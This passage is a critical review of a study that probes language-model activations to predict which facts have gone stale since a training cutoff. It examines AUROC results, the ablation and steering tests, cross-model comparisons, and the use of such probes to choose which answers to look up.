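The table compares the formula with the drift probe on the 92% of questions whose facts had changed at least once before the cutoff. The figures are AUROCs averaged over the six models.

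| Relation | Rate-of-change formula | Drift probe |
|---|---|---|
| Head of government | 0.790 | 0.930 |
| Head coach | 0.810 | 0.920 |
| Chair | 0.720 | 0.870 |
| Owner | 0.652 | 0.808 |
| All four together | 0.709 | 0.905 |

The probe leads on every relation, so it isn't just giving coaches higher scores than owners. It does best on heads of government, whose terms often have a scheduled end, and worst on owners, who have no terms. One would expect this pattern from a forecast, although the four relations differ in other ways too.

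For the remaining 8% of questions, ρ is 0, so the formula gives every fact a score of 0. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.777 on these. Even when a post has never changed hands on record, a model may have read other signs that it could, such as that its holder is 81, the club is losing or the company is for sale.

Elbadry and colleagues also counted how often each fact's office-holders or owners appear near a date, or a word such as "former" or "since", in Dolma, an open collection of training text. The probe's AUROC was 0.782 for the quarter of facts with the fewest such mentions and 0.945 for the quarter with the most. This fits the explanation above, because more dated text about a post gives a model more to base a forecast on. Dolma only approximates the models' training data, since none of the six was trained on exactly that collection.

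A model also needs an estimate of the current year to judge whether a term will have ended by the year in the question. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that models' verb tenses imply a current year close to the training cutoff, so this estimate may be available to a probe.

The model may not have needed to forecast some of the changes, because stated cutoffs are imprecise. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) gives no cutoff date for Qwen2.5 because the official documentation doesn't state an exact one. Elbadry and colleagues use June 2024. If the true cutoff was later, the model may have read about some of the changes that count as unknowable. In one check on this, the researchers discarded the 29% of training facts whose labels would change if the cutoff were up to a year earlier or later, and the drift probe's AUROC on an extended set of 18 relations fell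 only from 0.882 to 0.840. But they left the test set unchanged, so it could still contain changes that the model had read about.

Forecasts like these don't require the activations of the model that answers the question. In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) trained BERT, a small language model, to predict from a fact's wording how long it would stay true. For facts behind real search queries, the best version was within three years of the true duration 65% of the time, compared with 11% for always predicting the average. Their system lowered its confidence in an answer if the predicted duration was shorter than the time since the answering model's training data ended. This reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy by 50% to 60%.

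Elbadry and colleagues did not train a text-only classifier of this kind on their drift labels. Their formula is a weak substitute because it leaves out term limits, how long the current officeholder has served, and everything else a reader would know. So it is unclear how much of the drift probe's lead comes from information found only in the answering model's activations.

### Why truth probes score near chance

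Truth probes, including a classifier like Azaria and Mitchell's and contrast-consistent search, predicted drift with AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.55. These figures don't show that truth probes mistake outdated answers for true ones.

The test compares answers to questions that have drifted with answers to questions that haven't. Almost every answer in the first group is wrong, because the model could not know who had taken over. But most answers in the second group are wrong as well. Suppose a flawless correctness detector flags every wrong answer and no right one, and let c be the share of undrifted questions that the model answers correctly. If we compare a random answer from each group, the drifted one ranks higher with probability c and ties with probability 1 − c. A tie counts as half, so

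AUROC = c + (1 − c)/2 = 0.5 + c/2.

In the researchers' category counts, c ranges from about 0.08 for Qwen-2.5-7B to 0.24 for Gemma-2-9B. A perfect correctness detector would therefore predict drift with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.62. These counts include years before the cutoff, so c may differ on the test questions. Even so, an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.55 could come from a truth probe that scores every outdated answer low or from one that scores them all high.

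To tell which is right, an experimenter would compare a truth probe's scores for outdated answers with its scores for correct and fabricated ones. The paper doesn't make this comparison or report how accurately its own correctness probe identifies correct answers. That probe may fail to predict drift because correctness has little to do with drift in this dataset, or just because the probe is bad at detecting correctness.

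Entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens, averaged 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for stale recalls and 2.93 for fabrications. Models were therefore less certain on average about stale recalls than about correct answers, but the two groups overlapped. With a threshold at the 80th percentile of entropy, 55% of stale recalls still counted as confident, and 31% were more confident than the median correct answer.

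### Is drift separate from correctness and uncertainty?

Elbadry and colleagues argue that the models encode drift separately from whether an answer is right and how sure the model is. One piece of evidence is that the drift probe's direction is nearly perpendicular to those of the correctness and uncertainty probes. Across the models, its cosine was at most 0.08 with the correctness probe and 0.02 with the uncertainty probe, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical.

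Small cosines are weak evidence on their own. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, typically with a cosine of about ±0.016. The correctness and uncertainty probes were also close to perpendicular, with cosines of at most 0.15, even though correctness and uncertainty are clearly related and the two probes' scores had correlations of −0.13 to −0.40.

The directions look less separate when calculated as differences of averages, which requires no fitting. The cosine is then −0.15 to −0.45 between drift and correctness, and 0.09 to 0.60 between drift and uncertainty. The researchers attribute this overlap to unfamiliar names, which make a model both less accurate and less certain. They regard the fitted probe as the cleaner measure, and for detection they may be right. But fitting can tilt a direction away from any feature that overlaps with it, as Marks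 and Tegmark noted, so two fitted probes can be nearly perpendicular even if the model's own features overlap.

A second test removes a direction w from each activation h:

h′ = h − w(w·h)/(w·w).

Removing the direction w = (1, 0) from h = (3, 4) leaves h′ = (0, 4), so a linear probe can no longer use the first number. Removing the correctness and uncertainty directions and then retraining the drift probe changed its AUROC by at most 0.001. Repeating the removal ten times, with a newly trained direction each time, changed the AUROC by at most 0.007 for uncertainty and 0.012 for correctness. Removing ten random directions changed it by 0.001 to 0.002.

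This shows that the drift probe doesn't depend on a few correctness or uncertainty directions. It is weaker evidence that the properties are separate in general, because the same test changed the AUROC by at most 0.020 for correctness and uncertainty, even though the two are related.

Forecasting would also explain the independence. Whether a governor is in a final term has little to do with whether the model can name the governor, so a probe that detects the approaching end of a term should be nearly independent of correctness, even if the model has no record of which of its facts are out of date.

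### What patching and steering add

The researchers also used activation patching to find out where a stated year affects the answer. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the year, such as 2016 and 2024, and had different answers. They copied an activation from the first prompt into the second and calculated

recovery = (d_patched − d_second) / (d_first − d_second).

Here d is the logit of the first prompt's answer minus the logit of the second prompt's answer. Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities. If d is 4 on the first prompt, −2 on the second and 2.5 after copying, recovery is 4.5/6, or 0.75.

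Copying the activation at the end of the subject's name gave recoveries of up to 1.06 in Llama-2-7B and 0.94 in Mistral-7B. In the other four models, this had almost no effect (0.012 at most), but copying the activation at the end of the prompt gave recoveries of 0.86 to 1.00. Elbadry and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra tokens that the newer models' chat format puts before the answer. Like the earlier experiments on dated recall, this one does not test whether the model registers that a fact has since changed.

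They then compared how much each layer contributes to a stale answer and to a fabricated one. The two curves correlated at 0.815 to 0.997, and they peaked at the same layer in every model. The researchers think this is why confidence doesn't separate the two kinds of answer. The explanation would be stronger if correct answers followed a different curve.

To test whether the models use a drift signal, the researchers calculated a steering direction, the difference between the average activations for stale recalls and for correct answers about heads of government. Removing this direction changed none of 300 answers from Llama-2-7B and 4% to 9% of the answers from three other models. So the models seem to make little use of the signal when they answer normally.

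Adding the direction had clearer effects. In all five models tested, it lowered the logit of the stale answer by 1.7 to 6.5. The logit of the current office-holder rose by 4.04 in Gemma-2-9B but only by 0.03 in Llama-2-7B. When the model's answer was already correct, adding the direction tended to lower that answer's logit and, in three of the five models, raised the logits of former office-holders. The direction seems to shift the model from the answer it would otherwise give towards competing answers. Elbadry and colleagues accept this and describe it as competition between office-holders rather than staleness.

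The steering direction is also almost perpendicular to the drift probe, with an average cosine of 0.063. The steering results are therefore weak evidence about the signal that the drift probe detects.

### The same question for models with different cutoffs

The researchers' main evidence that the probe reads a model's own knowledge comes from comparing models. They took questions whose answer changed between two models' cutoffs, gave both models exactly the same text, and scored each model with its own drift probe. The model with the earlier cutoff almost always had the higher score, with a probability between 0.975 and 0.998 for every pair.

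Elbadry and colleagues argue that this rules out every explanation based on the wording of the question, because the wording is the same for both models. That would be true if both models had the same probe, but each probe learned from labels based on its own model's cutoff. For example, the question about Pennsylvania in 2024 has the label "drifted" for Llama-2-7B and "not drifted" for Mistral-7B.

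The researchers' comparison would come out the same if each probe detected only the year a question was about, and nothing about its model's knowledge. If the probes were trained on questions about every year, the one for Llama-2-7B would learn that answers for 2023 onwards have often changed, and the one for Qwen-2.5-7B would learn the same about 2025 onwards. The first would then give a question about 2024 a high score, and the second would give it a low one.

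The comparison also seems to include facts that the probes were trained on. For Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, it uses 985 questions, or 28% of the dataset, while a 20% test set would contain only about 700. This seems to be nearly every eligible question, since 618 answers changed between the Llama-2 and Mistral cutoffs and 368 between the Mistral and Qwen cutoffs, for a total of 986. Unless the researchers scored each question with a probe trained on other facts, as they did in one of their lookup tests, both probes were trained on most of these questions, with opposite labels. Memorization would then explain part of the near-perfect separation.

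Repeating the comparison on held-out facts would remove the second problem but not the first. A better experiment would keep the same probe, train Llama-2-7B further on news from 2023, and score the Pennsylvania question again. If the score fell for facts that the news covered and stayed the same for similar facts that it left out, the probe would be responding to what the model had learned. The experimenter would also have to check that the extra training hadn't shifted the activations in some general way that made the old probe unreliable.

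### Using the probe to decide what to look up

Searching for every answer is slow and expensive, so it helps to know which answers most need checking. Elbadry and colleagues simulated selective checking by ranking the test questions with various methods and supplying the correct answers, with dates, for the top 20%. The table shows the share of outdated facts that each method found, averaged over the models.

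| Method of choosing questions | Outdated facts found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% |
| Semantic entropy (variation in meaning between repeated answers) | 24% |
| Correctness probe | 29% |
| Entropy of the first token | 45% |
| Rate-of-change formula | 49% |
| Drift probe | 63% |

This result is useful even if the probe is only forecasting, since a good forecast is a good reason to check an answer. Reaching 76.5% accuracy required looking up 20% of questions with the drift probe and 29% with first-token entropy. For facts with no recorded change before the cutoff, the drift probe's advantage over entropy shrank to 48% against 44%.

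A second test covered only answers that named a real past or present holder, so it left out fabrications. The drift probe detected 66% of the outdated answers on average across four models, and the best of nine other methods detected 34%. The lead varied between models, from 84% against 38% in Qwen-2.5-7B to 54% against 46% in Llama-3.1-8B.

The accuracy figures are hard to reconcile with the category counts. Looking up a random 20% of questions gave 71.7% accuracy, which implies the models were right about 65% of the time without lookup. In the category counts, no model answered more than 22% of all the questions correctly. The accuracy figures must therefore come from a narrower set of questions or a more generous scoring rule.

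Whether the correctness probe's 29% is a good result depends on how many answers were wrong. A flawless correctness probe would use lookups on fabricated answers as readily as on outdated ones. If 80% of answers were wrong, looking up 20% of answers would find a quarter of the outdated ones, so 29% would be a good result. If only 35% were wrong, it would find 57%, and 29% would be poor.

The simulation also assumes that every lookup returns the right answer. Ahmed and colleagues tested what happens when a search returns an outdated document. They collected 317 official recommendations, rules and software instructions that were later reversed, and gave models a document with the old version. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 30% of its correct medical answers and Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 37%, even without being told to trust the document. When told to trust it, GPT-5.5 gave up 74 of 83 correct medical answers.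 A drift probe that sends more questions to a poor search tool could therefore introduce errors.

### Larger models, other subjects and other places

The six models have between two and nine billion parameters and cutoffs from 2022 to 2024. Newer and larger models still give outdated answers. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), GPT-5 gave the current answer to 71% of medical questions and an outdated one to 15%. A brief literature search in December 2026 found no replication of the drift probe on the same models or on larger ones.

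The closest independent test is a small probe experiment by Ahmed and colleagues. Their probe had to predict, from the activation just before the answer, whether the model would give the current version of a fact or the old one. All of the facts had changed, so predicting which facts change would not help the probe. The experiment compared the probe with a classifier that used only the text of the question. The table gives the AUROCs.

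| Model and subject | Questions | Probe | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | 75 | 0.631 | 0.411 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, software | 17 | 0.714 | 0.571 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, platform policy | 12 | 0.850 | 0.400 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, law | 36 | 0.316 | 0.461 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 81 | 0.674 | 0.549 |

These results are much weaker than the drift probe's, and in law the probe did worse than guessing. The samples are too small to say much about any one subject. Still, this task is closer to what a user needs, because it concerns the answer the model is about to give. The probe may also be detecting how well the model knows the subject, and Ahmed and colleagues do not claim that it recognises which answer is current.

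Another experiment tested models with about 70 billion parameters on 50 of the reversals. Each model was given an old recommendation and a date before or after it lapsed, and had to choose which of two answers applied. Given only the date, Qwen2.5-72B chose the old answer 12 percentage points more often when it was still valid than when it had lapsed. When the prompt stated when the recommendation stopped applying, the difference rose to 100 points. For Llama-3.1-70B, it rose from 14 points to 94.

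Copying the activations at the date from one prompt into the other switched the models' preference almost completely. This is expected at the first layer, where copying them amounts to changing the date in the prompt. Some of the attention heads that carried the effect also helped the models compare ordinary dates and check whether a number was above a threshold. Larger models can evidently work out that a rule has lapsed if they know its end date, but they often don't know that date when the change came after their training cutoff.

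The drift experiments don't test whether a probe can detect answers that are true only in another place. Every question about a governor or a coach names the state or club, and the labels record only whether the person in the post changed over time. If a model gave England's drinking age to someone in Albany, there would be no reason to expect a drift probe to score the question highly, because neither place's drinking age has changed since the model's cutoff.
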